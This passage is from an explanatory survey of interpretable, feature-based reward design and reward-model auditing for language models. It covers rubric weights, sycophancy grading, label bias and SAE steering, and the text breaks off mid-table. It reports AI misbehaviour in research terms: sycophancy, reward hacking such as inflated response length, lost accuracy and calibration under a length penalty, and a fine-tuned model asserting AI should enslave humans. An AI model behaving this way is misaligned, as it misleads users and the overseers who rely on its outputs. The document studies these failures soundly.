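### Political lean, helpfulness and harm

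For political lean, the researchers trained each policy on 1,000 questions from 18 issue areas and tested it on new questions from those areas and from seven others, including abortion, guns and climate. Changing the weight moved all three models in the intended direction, including on the held-out issues. The range this produced was comparable to the range across a collection of existing open and closed models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

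Raising the helpfulness weight made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on held-out kinds of request, such as those for psychological manipulation. The test's design partly explains this side effect. The researchers kept only prompts for which the more helpful dataset response was also the less safe one. The judge also defined helpfulness as getting the requester's job done, so usable instructions for a crime could get full marks and a refusal got zero. On these prompts, a more helpful response was almost bound to be more harmful. The experiment does show that a designer can choose a point on this trade-off by changing the weight, without collecting new preference judgements.

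The researchers also varied the political and helpfulness weights together to look for spillover. Changing the political weight left harmfulness fairly stable. Raising the helpfulness weight generally kept the policies in the same political order but made some of them more liberal, especially Gemma when its political weight was strongly conservative. These results are encouraging, but the test was probably easy. Political questions and harmful requests had separate candidates, and the candidates for a harmful request may differ so little in their political arguments that the political weight barely affects which one is chosen.

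General abilities also held up fairly well. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, varied little with the weights. On IFEval, Gemma generally scored above its untrained version, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored below theirs. But each test had only 200 questions, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, and a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

The study doesn't compare the helpfulness of its policies with that of preference-tuned ones. The researchers trained policies with learned reward models only in the experiment on gender bias, where they measured stereotyping, MMLU and IFEval. So we don't know whether a policy aligned with interpretable features would answer ordinary requests as well as one trained with DPO on the same prompts.

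### Why a weight can reach beyond its own feature

Correlations between features are one source of spillover. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses their effect in reinforcement learning with several rewards. The method rewrites the rewards as uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the originals. Summing the original rewards with weights $\mathbf{w}$ is equivalent to summing these components with weights $\Sigma^{1/2}\mathbf{w}$, where $\Sigma$ contains the correlations between the rewards.

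Suppose that helpfulness and detail have a correlation of 0.5, and a designer gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0. The uncorrelated component that tracks helpfulness then gets a weight of about 0.97, and the one that tracks detail gets about 0.26 instead of 0. In the paper's measurements, terms that link different rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of the summed signal with two rewards and 57% with four.

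The sum is still correct because it gives each original feature the weight the designer chose. But a designer who wants more helpfulness with the same amount of detail will probably also need to lower the weight on detail.

A weight's effect also depends on the criterion's gain, which is the difference between the judge's scores for responses that meet the criterion and those that don't. When Fan and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9. With equal weights, a criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the mean therefore changes the reward about 2.5 times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below.

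These differences in gain affect which response scores higher. The judge's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the differences favoured the response that met more criteria, but only 86.4% when they favoured the other. Gaebler and colleagues scaled their settings by the spread of the whole reward, which doesn't correct for differences between individual items.

### Scoring sycophancy by asking again

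The researchers first graded the sycophancy item by signs such as praising language. But some poems deserve praise, and a policy trained to avoid praise could become colder without becoming more independent. They therefore switched to counterfactual grading to test whether the user's opinion changed the model's judgement.

The grader rewrites the conversation to remove the user's opinion, leaving the poem or proof unchanged. A fresh copy of the model answers this neutral version. The grader then compares the substance of the two answers and records how far the original answer moved from the neutral one, from 0 to 4, and whether it moved towards or away from what the user wanted to hear. It ignores differences in warmth, wording and length.

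Suppose a user dislikes a poem and the model rates it 2 out of 5, while the fresh copy gives it 4. The rating has moved towards the user's view, which counts as sycophancy. If the model had rated the poem 5, the rating would have moved away from the user's view, which counts as a separate item, "performative independence". The scores are noisy, since two answers can also differ by chance.

Sycophancy got a positive weight in Gemma's fitted baseline reward, even though Gemma had the whole constitution in its prompt while ranking the responses, and the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma favoured sycophantic responses, because overlapping features can produce misleading signs, as readability did in Go and colleagues' regression. But it gives a designer a specific feature to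 investigate. Learned reward models can also pick up sycophancy, as OpenAI notes, but they have no weight that would reveal it.

The researchers then penalized both sycophancy and performative independence, so that a policy couldn't improve its reward by contradicting users. They tested each policy by showing it the same text twice, once from a user who liked it and once from a user who disliked it, and measuring the average gap between its ratings. The gap shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, although training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. With stronger penalties, the gap fell below those of the existing models used for comparison. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because noisy grading sometimes favoured the more sycophantic candidate.

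A designer can also rule out such weights in advance. The researchers refitted the rewards, allowing only zero or positive weights on desirable behaviours and zero or negative weights on undesirable ones, and left the two political items unconstrained. The results were similar, and the rewards agreed with the learned reward models nearly as well as before. Such a constraint can stop a reward from favouring sycophancy, but it doesn't guarantee a penalty, because the fitted weight may be zero.

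### Why a short list of features can keep out bias

The sycophancy fix depended on having an item for sycophancy. Some biases depend on information that isn't in the features, which makes them hard to learn with a weighted sum of those features. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by having the policy read a description of a person and recommend either a job in which at least 90% of workers are women or one in which at most 10% are. Each description came in two versions that differed only in the name, such as Ashley or Michael, and the matching pronouns.

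Before the researchers added any bias, 52% to 58% of the preference labels matched the gender stereotype, depending on the model. They flipped a growing share of the remaining labels until all the labels matched. At each level of bias, they refitted the rubric weights and fine-tuned five learned reward models with up to 27 billion parameters. They then used each reward to select training responses for both versions of 1,000 new cases.

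As the bias in the labels grew, GPT-OSS policies trained with the learned reward models made substantially more stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The same was true for film recommendations, which weren't part of the training. Results were similar for Gemma and Qwen.

A reward can learn this bias only by favouring the mostly female job for Ashley and the mostly male job for Michael. A neural network that reads the whole conversation can do that. The rubric has an item for treating similar people differently, which the grader scores by asking again without the demographic details. The score is the same whichever group benefits, so no weight on that item can favour a stereotyped choice over its opposite. The reward could still learn the bias through another feature that happens to correlate with stereotyped choices.

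The comparison wasn't entirely even. The learned reward models were fine-tuned only on 400 hiring pairs, whereas the rubric weights came from 200 hiring pairs and the unaltered rankings from the three other tasks. If each pick in a ranking counts as one choice, hiring supplied only about 6% of the rubric's data. Some of the rubric's stability may therefore come from the other tasks' data outweighing the hiring pairs.

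A cleaner test comes from university admissions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, with scores from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores by an average of $b$ points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models to predict the altered scores. They measured bias as the difference in a model's prediction when the same application appeared to come from a man instead of a woman:

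$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + 2b \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(\text{male version}) - \pi(\text{female version})\big].$$

Here $\text{bias}_0$ is the bias the model would have without the altered scores, and $\pi$ is the probability that an applicant is male, given only the features. When the features came from a standard text embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from the application, the expected difference was 0.91. An advantage of $b=1$ then adds about 1.8 points of bias, and $b=2.5$ adds about 4.6. The second term is zero if switching the apparent gender leaves the features unchanged, however biased the scores are.

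The researchers built a rubric of 396 criteria with the admissions staff, leaving out demographic details. Models that used it showed almost no bias at any value of $b$. Given a random man and a random woman, a classifier using the rubric scores identified which was which 61.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% using the text embeddings. Making the applications gender-neutral before embedding them lowered the second figure only to 81.3%, so hiding names and pronouns doesn't fully hide gender.

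The rubric models were worse at predicting the altered scores but better at predicting the original ones. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) explain how using less information can help. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer. But a model trained to predict arrests will use the address to rate that person as the greater risk.

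More generally, they proved that dropping a feature improves a linear prediction of the true outcome if, with the other features held fixed, the feature has opposite correlations with the label and the true outcome. A designer can measure the correlation with the label but usually has to guess the correlation with the true outcome, because the true outcome isn't in the data.

Restricting a rubric to certain features can't remove a bias that acts through one of them. Isley and colleagues simulated scores that favoured graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The quality of the admitted class fell as this advantage grew, because the rubric included what people had studied. Similarly, if a rubric includes length, its fitted weights can reflect annotators' preference for long answers.

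### When a policy learns from its own responses

Gaebler and colleagues never used the reward to score anything that the policy wrote during training. They leave open what would happen under reinforcement learning, where a policy can find high-scoring responses that nobody prepared. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, responses nearly tripled in length during training.

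Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a single weight under these conditions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a learned reward model and subtracted a penalty from its score for every token. As they raised the penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right. None of this happened when they trained without the penalty.

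A likely reason is that caveats add words, so a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to treat an answer without hedging as more confident. The main reward in this experiment was a neural network, so a reward made entirely of named features might behave differently. But Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric carries the same danger, because training could push a policy towards any behaviour the rubric leaves out.

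The penalty had no effect on MMLU, one of the two general tests that Gaebler and colleagues used, so that test would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the true quality of every response is known. That depends on what the trained policy writes. They recommend testing the policy's own responses and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

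Gaebler and colleagues tested new responses from their trained policies, but they didn't track length or confidence. They reweighted only 8 of the 89 features, with one training run per setting.

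## What can an auditor learn by reading the reward?

Gaebler and colleagues noticed Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy in a list of weights. A learned reward model has no such list, so an auditor has to test it from outside or fit a readable description to its scores. Both approaches have exposed serious faults, but the descriptions are incomplete. One from OpenAI matches the reward model's preference in about three of every four comparisons. With a feature-based reward, an auditor can read the same formula that training uses. But a language model usually supplies the scores in that formula, and even a fully readable reward doesn't show what the policy will learn from it.

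### What an auditor needs

A reward is transparent if people can read its features and weights. It is auditable if an outsider can check what it rewards in practice and whether training followed it, which requires the developer to publish more than the features and weights.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Features and their definitions | Look for missing or objectionable criteria |
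| Weights | Work out how the formula trades one feature against another |
| The judge model and its prompts | Score new responses, including ones written to expose a fault |
| Training responses and their raw scores | Recompute the rewards and compare them with the training records |

A list of the reward's features alone can mislead an auditor. It can include features that have no effect on training, as with most of the criteria that Gaebler and colleagues drew from Anthropic's constitution. It can also omit the most important term. Mu and colleagues added their rules to a learned reward model's score, which a list of the rules would leave out.

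The judge matters as much as the weights. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify answers as accurate or inaccurate. More detailed prompts made the judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. *Autorubric* (2026) found that two judges with the same criteria agreed on only 75% to 83% of verdicts, depending on whose research reports they graded.

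An outside auditor also needs the original scores, because rerunning the same judge can give a different answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an average of 13.6% of verdicts flipped on repetition when the judge sampled its output at random. The original scores let an auditor check the reported reward with simple arithmetic. Without them, an auditor who reruns the judge and gets a different reward can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or misreporting.

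### Testing a learned reward model from outside

An auditor can learn a lot about a reward model without any explanation of its scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

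Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma put "love" and "wonder" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama put "freedom" at the top and mostly code fragments at the bottom, but its second-lowest token was "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses used for training, so the models learn to penalize the names themselves.

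They also compared the models with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that ranks people, things and ideas from Wikipedia. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with one another. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. ArmoRM, despite its 19 named ratings, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The visitors don't represent people in general, and one-word answers are unlike the responses that reward models usually score. Still, a developer would want to know about the low scores for minority groups before training a policy.

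Publishing the preference data wouldn't have revealed all of this to an auditor. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models that developers build reward models from. The difference remained when they trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same comparisons with the same settings.

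Other audits look for specific faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. It also found new biases towards the styles of particular models and towards the order of answers. Audits can also lead to repairs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then used edited responses to discard explanations that didn't hold. This left six suspected faults, including a preference for redundant elaboration and for prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these faults made three reward models more robust to superficial cues and largely preserved their general accuracy.

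### Turning a reward model into a rubric

OpenAI has tried to describe a whole reward model in words. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method called ARGO, which searches for the rubric that makes a judge agree with the reward model as closely as possible. The judge is a fixed reasoning model, so only the rubric changes. ARGO minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big],$$

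where each $P$ is the probability that the first response is better. The objective compares degrees of confidence as well as choices. Suppose the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance. The divergence is 0.007 if the rubric leads the judge to say 75%, 0.19 if the judge says 50%, and 0.83 if it says 20%.

A language model writes candidate rubrics, the judge applies each one to a set of response pairs, and reinforcement learning trains the writer to produce rubrics with higher agreement. Before the next round, ARGO rewrites the writer's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

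Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models for two groups of people. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. One of the best rubrics for Population A ranked relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code or lists second, and accuracy fourth. It described the deliverables as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to the rubric, the reward model also seemed to score responses higher for accepting the user's premise and lower for refusing to guess. For Population B, the rubric ranked accuracy second and penalized false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

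An auditor could take these rubrics as a warning that a policy trained on Population A's reward could learn to deliver exactly what users request while making more factual errors. But the two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the differences between their rubrics may not be due to taste alone. In a separate test on web pages, ARGO's rubric gave more weight to content and appearance than to whether a page worked. The reward model had indeed preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons.

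For Population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to people's raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, which makes its labels easier to describe. They don't state which labels they used to score the rubrics fitted to raw choices. If they used the reward model's labels, part of the gap arises because only the first group of rubrics was fitted to them.

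The search also moved away from explicit weights. Early rubrics for Population B had complicated rules that capped the score when a response failed some condition. Later ones had percentages, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. The last rubrics, which described the reward model most accurately, had few caps or weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, so an outsider can't recompute a score from them.

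A developer who dislikes the line about minor inaccuracies could delete it and train a policy with the edited rubric. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether such edits would lead to better policies, and they recommend training policies on edited rubrics to find out. Gaebler and colleagues found that their policies did respond to edited weights, but they started from a written constitution, not a description of an existing reward model.

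*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) instead recovers a weighted list of objectives. Its method, Obj-Disco, examines copies of a policy saved at different points in training. A language model proposes objectives that could explain how the responses are changing, and the method adds the one that most reduces the error in predicting the reward. It then finds the cases that the list still predicts worst and repeats the process.

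In one test, the researchers trained a policy with a small open reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. Obj-Disco's list of objectives gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer responses and 0.08 to "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Obj-Disco found at least one misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials, compared with 44.1% for a fixed list of 15 objectives. A language model asked to guess the objectives from a random sample of responses never found one. An auditor who ran Obj-Disco only once would have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem.

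Chen and colleagues report that their lists capture more than 90% of reward behaviour. To calculate this figure, they train a new policy on a list, measure its average score under the original reward, and divide by the average score of a policy trained on the original reward. This ratio doesn't measure agreement on individual responses, and it can be high even when the list recovers much less of the improvement from training. For example, if the original reward averages 8 before training, 10 after normal training and 9.2 after training on the list, the ratio is 92%, but the list has recovered only 60% of the improvement. When people chose which of four policies' responses most resembled those of the originally trained policy, they picked Obj-Disco's 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

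### Describing the preferences behind the reward

An auditor can also study the comparisons a reward model was trained on. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) compresses these into a short list of principles. A language model suggests principles that could explain individual choices, such as picking the more polite response. The method then merges similar suggestions, tests how often each one predicts the recorded choice, and keeps the best predictors.

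Such a list is hard to test because a language model already shares many human preferences and predicts them well without help. The researchers therefore reversed every label in a set of human comparisons. GPT-4o matched the reversed labels 27% of the time by default and 66% of the time with principles extracted from 65 comparisons. With the original labels, it was only as accurate with the principles as without them. The principles also revealed biases. In two large datasets, choosing the "overly lengthy" response predicted people's choices about 57% of the time.

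In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference with about four of 32 features. This finds features without asking a language model to guess the reasons for a preference. A language model then names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how the feature affects the chance that a response is chosen, with length held constant.

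Across seven datasets, the features achieved an average AUC of 0.672 and a learned reward model achieved 0.766, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators had also written explanations for their choices. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

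The most important finding was that Chatbot Arena users often voted against refusals. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the rival response often contained unsafe content. Inverse Constitutional AI had missed this preference. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of safety questions right, up from 8.9%, where random guessing would have scored 25%. It showed no significant loss elsewhere.

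Both methods infer reasons after the fact. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries gave their reasons directly. They ranked four responses to each prompt, rated criteria from −10 to +10, and could add criteria of their own. The prompts were about contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

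In the full version, each criterion contributes its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt and weights them equally. With either version, individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time.

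In a follow-up study, the scores ordered 75% or 76% of pairs the same way as the group's average ranking, but only 61% and 58% on the original responses. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the responses differed. The follow-up compared each prompt's top-ranked original response with two rewrites of it, one of them designed to meet more of the criteria.

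An auditor can easily question CoVal's scores by changing the criteria behind them, which a learned reward model's score doesn't allow. In one example, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking's response meets all four criteria. GPT-5-Chat's misses two because it doesn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love and doesn't provide conversation starters with a script. An auditor who thinks a model shouldn't tell parents to express love can delete that criterion. GPT-5-Thinking then meets all three remaining criteria, and GPT-5-Chat meets two because it still lacks the script.

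### What a partial match leaves out

A learned reward model's preferences still affect training when a description of the model omits them. Suppose a reward model strongly favours responses that flatter the user's profession, but this preference decides only 1% of the comparisons in a test set. A description that omits it loses at most one percentage point of agreement. During training, however, the policy can learn to flatter every user. Even 99% agreement on existing responses wouldn't rule this out, and ARGO's agreement was about 76%.

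A feature-based reward is also incomplete, but it can't directly reward a behavior it has no feature for. If it has no feature for flattery, flattery can raise the reward only by raising the score on another feature. Developers can measure the incompleteness by how much worse the reward predicts what people want.

That loss may be large for open-ended responses. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to find the main dimensions on which options differ. Ten or 15 named dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films or wines, but 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among chatbot responses. Much of the remaining variation probably has little to do with quality, so these figures don't show how well the dimensions would predict preferences.

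### The judge behind the scores

A feature-based reward replaces one opaque score with several smaller ones. Each criterion is readable, but the judge may not apply it as written. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the numbers on a scale while keeping the descriptions, so that "excellent" was 1 instead of 5. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same verdicts once its scores were converted back to the original scale. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time when the scale stayed the same, but only 80.8% when it was reversed. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement fell by more than the researchers' tolerance in 30 of 35 cases.

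A judge can also apply a criterion too literally. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges' scores with those of human raters, who sometimes relied on conventions that the rubric didn't state. For example, when rating a language learner's essay, they compared it with other learners' essays. On such criteria, all the language model judges differed from the raters in the same direction, although other shared biases could also explain this. An auditor couldn't discover the missing convention by reading the criterion and the prompt.

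The problem is worse when the judge combines the criteria itself. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that uses a judge's scores on separate criteria to predict its overall verdict. The scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. When the reward is a published weighted sum, the criterion scores determine it completely. An auditor can then check the judge against human labels one criterion at a time, as Mu and colleagues did.

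### Why a single weight can mislead

Weights are hard to interpret when features rise and fall together. Suppose researchers collect quality ratings for a set of responses and fit weights to two features, helpfulness and detail, after rescaling everything to a variance of 1. If the features have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other and correlations of $c_h$ and $c_d$ with the quality rating, linear regression gives

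$$w_h = \frac{c_h - \rho\,c_d}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad w_d = \frac{c_d - \rho\,c_h}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The table applies these formulas to two invented samples that differ only in how closely detail goes with quality.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between helpfulness and detail | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between helpfulness and quality | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between detail and quality | 0.50 | 0.58 |
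| Weight on helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Weight on detail | −0.21 | +0.21 |
| Variation in quality explained | 36.8% | 36.8% |

The two formulas explain quality equally well, but the weight on detail changes sign between them. The weight on readability also changed sign between Go and colleagues' two scorers. With 100 responses per sample, each formula's weights have a standard error of about 0.18, so chance alone could easily produce either sign for detail.

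In sample 1, more detailed responses tend to get higher rewards even though the weight on detail is negative. A response with one more unit of detail has, on average, 0.9 more units of helpfulness, so its reward rises by 0.9 × 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.50. The reward falls only if the extra unit of detail comes with less than about 0.27 extra units of helpfulness. An auditor therefore needs the correlations between features as well as the weights. PARED's length coefficients are even harder to interpret, because length also appears in squared and product terms.

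A fitted weight also may not reflect people's values. In one of Movva and colleagues' datasets, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Their examples suggest that people rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions they had asked. A reward model trained on this data could wrongly penalise the topic where it is relevant.

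Readable weights give people a chance to correct such mistakes. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants what a model had inferred from each of their choices and let them edit those inferences. The edits improved predictions of the participants' later choices in experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, each with about 450 people.

### From the reward to the policy

Even a fully readable reward shows only what training encouraged. The policy is still a neural network, and it can change in ways the features don't measure. An auditor reading Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty would have predicted shorter answers, but not the drop in accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues point to a more extreme case, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, using legible training examples that contained only code, and the model then asserted that AI should enslave humans.

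An auditor can check whether training followed the reward by using the published features to score responses from before and after training, then seeing whether the scores changed as the weights imply. To find out what else changed, the auditor has to test the trained policy on properties that the reward doesn't include.

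## Can features inside the model be used instead?

Rubrics and formulas score what a policy writes. Researchers have also looked for interpretable features inside the policy, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes the policy's internal activity with a few active entries from a large dictionary. A designer can steer the model by turning these features up or down while it writes, or compute a reward from them. One reward model built on SAE features beat larger conventional ones on a benchmark. Steering has been less successful. It improved some weak models with little compute, but fell well behind DPO on the one model where DPO clearly worked. In another experiment, steering fitted the preference data better than full fine-tuning did, but the model's answers became almost unreadable.

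### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The model has far more concepts to represent than the list has numbers, so a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. Many concepts seem to correspond instead to directions, which are patterns across the whole list.

An SAE tries to find these directions. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder rebuilds the original from that list:

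$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{f}\|_1.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. One SAE in the study has about 65,000 features, and an average of 73 are active on each token.

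Each feature has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction. To steer the model with feature $i$, a researcher adds a multiple of that column to the activation and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \lambda W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}.$$

If an activation had only three numbers, (2, 1, 0), and the feature's direction were (0, 0.6, 0.8), then setting $\lambda$ to 5 would change the activation to (2, 4, 4). A negative $\lambda$ pushes the model away from the feature.

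Designers don't choose which features the autoencoder learns. Each feature is labeled afterwards, usually by a language model that reads passages where the feature is active and describes what they have in common. A designer who wants to penalize sycophancy can write a criterion for it, but can use a sycophancy feature only if the autoencoder happened to learn one.

The labels can also be wrong. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o described one feature as consistently related to communication, privacy and ethics. One of its three example passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", a stock closing line with no ethical content. GPT-4o described another feature as active only in derogatory, offensive or illegal contexts, but that feature's examples include a mild joke about three tourists in a bar.

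Even an accurate label describes only what activates a feature. Adding the feature's direction might have an effect the label doesn't describe, so researchers have to test that separately.

### Steering towards a topic

AxBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. In the AxBench paper, SAE steering did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

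Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poor labels were partly to blame. They relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave each feature a tag that its activity predicted well. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all of them. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering then came close to the published AxBench score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's parameters, but prompting still did better.

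These results probably make SAE steering look better than it is. The researchers kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while the LoRA score covers AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with the old labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier.

Most of the new labels seemed right. When the researchers counted only whether the concept appeared, SAE steering did almost as well as prompting, so the remaining gap must come mostly from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage of the subject model", which makes it more useful for research than for a product.

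### Training an adapter to steer many features

A designer who wants a more helpful model can't just turn up one topic. Many features have to change together, and which ones depends on the prompt. Ferrao and colleagues train a small network to choose them, in a method called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). The language model and the SAE stay frozen. At one layer, the small network, called an adapter, reads the activation and produces an adjustment for every SAE feature:

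$$\mathbf{v} = \mathrm{sign}(W_a\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_a)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|W_a\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_a| - \boldsymbol{\tau}\big).$$

The thresholds $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ remove small adjustments. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw value of 2 becomes +1.5 and raises the feature, −0.8 becomes −0.3 and lowers it, and 0.3 becomes zero and leaves it alone. The method then rebuilds the activation from the adjusted features:

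$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}} = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{v})\big) + \big(\mathbf{x} - \mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{f})\big).$$

Dec is the SAE's decoder. The last bracketed term adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so an adapter that changes nothing leaves the model exactly as it was.

The researchers trained the adapter with the SimPO loss, which pushes the policy to make preferred responses more probable per token than rejected ones. They added a penalty on the size of $\mathbf{v}$ to keep the number of adjustments small. The final adapters changed an average of 95 features per token in Gemma-2-2B and 58 in Gemma-2-9B.

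Adjustments that varied with the context lowered the loss much more than a fixed adjustment did. For the 2B model, adding the same vector at every token lowered the loss from 6.99 to 5.39 at best, while the adapter lowered it to 2.58.

The preference pairs came from a version of the UltraFeedback dataset labelled by ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 named ratings. The adapter therefore learned ArmoRM's preferences, which may differ from people's.

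### A low preference loss and unreadable answers

The table compares each starting model with FSRL and with full SimPO training, which can change all the model's parameters. MMLU tests knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last column shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, which the researchers measured only for the starting models and FSRL.

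| Policy | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Preference loss | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, starting model | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 | 6.99 | 8.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B, full SimPO | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 | 2.19 | |
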